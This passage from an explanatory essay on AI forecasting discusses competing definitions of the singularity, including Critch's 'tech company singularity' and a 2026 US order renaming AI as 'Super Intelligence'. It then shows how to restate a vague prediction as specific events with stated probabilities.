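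A reader objected that technology isn't accelerating. American productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. The reply was that many people who expect a singularity expect a break in the trend, not a smooth exponential. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the idea harder to test, because slow growth is evidence against an exponential already under way but is compatible with a break at any later date. People who use "singularity" in this sense still need to describe what would set off the break.

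The AI researcher Andrew Critch used "tech company singularity" for the moment when a technology company becomes "fully general", meaning that it could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort once its board and chief executive decided to. In 2021 he predicted that this would happen between 2030 and 2035, and nine months later he revised the range to 2027–2033. He distinguished it from an "AI singularity", the transition from narrow AI to AGI, and thought either might come first.

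Critch's version has advantages for a forecaster. It specifies an event and includes a gap of about a year between a decision and its effect on an industry. It also avoids the argument over whether a machine is truly intelligent, because it depends on what the company can do.

But a company may never use the ability, for example because it fears regulators, and outsiders would then have trouble knowing the ability existed. The definition would also need a rule about takeovers, since a rich enough company could lead an industry within a year by buying the firm that already does. And a company that could enter any industry might choose only one, so the event makes many changes close together possible but not certain.

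### When a government changes the meaning

A term with a clear technical meaning can soon lose it. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered American federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name applies to the same systems that the law already called AI. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress.

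*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter therefore qualifies as a Super Intelligence. By this definition, Musk's claim in November that superintelligence had arrived was true, and the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would also ban satellite navigation.

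The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé pointed out that the term already had a specific meaning. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reports that he doubted the new name would catch on unless technology leaders adopted it. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk did so within weeks, and Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* describes them using it on calls with investors.

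Others have refused, including California's governor, who told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Even federal agencies mix the two terms, and Giella found a State Department page that uses both. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2035" now needs a definition as much as a forecast of the singularity does.

### One vague sentence, made precise

Any term can drift in meaning, so a forecaster is safer describing what will happen. The forecast "The singularity will come in the 2030s and change everything" gives a rough date, but no one could agree afterwards whether it had come true.

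The first step is to choose the event, which could be AI becoming able to do all the work of a leading AI company's research staff at no greater cost, as judged by an outside auditor. This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues mean by automatable research, and it would count even if the company dismissed no one.

Forecasters then have to turn "change everything" into a list. They should count changes in several parts of life, because the idea is that many changes arrive together.

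| Measure | Recent level | Counts as a change if |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs approved in the United States | About 50 a year | More than 250 in one year |
| Growth of world output | About 3 per cent a year | More than 30 per cent in one year |
| American adults working or looking for work | About 63 per cent | Below 50 per cent |
| World electricity generation | Doubled in about 25 years | Doubles within 5 years |

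With invented probabilities, the forecast might read:

> There is a 50 per cent chance that this event will happen by the end of 2035. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least three of the four changes will first occur within the following ten years. If the event has not happened by the end of 2045, there is a 2 per cent chance that at least three of them will have occurred by then.

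Combining the first two figures gives a 15 per cent chance that the event happens by 2035 and at least three changes follow within ten years. The gap between 30 per cent and 2 per cent reflects the choke-point idea, because the forecaster thinks the changes are much more likely if AI can do the research. Changes that come before the event don't count toward the 30 per cent, so widespread job losses in 2031 couldn't make up for a wrong forecast about what research AI would do in 2035.

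The forecast doesn't cover whether the changes would be good for people, which would need its own probability. But it lets critics say which estimate they dispute. In response to the original sentence, they would probably have said only that they didn't believe in the singularity. With the forecast, someone who expects slow diffusion could accept the 50 per cent and lower the 30 per cent to 5, while someone who doubts that AI can replace researchers could lower the 50 per cent and keep the rest.
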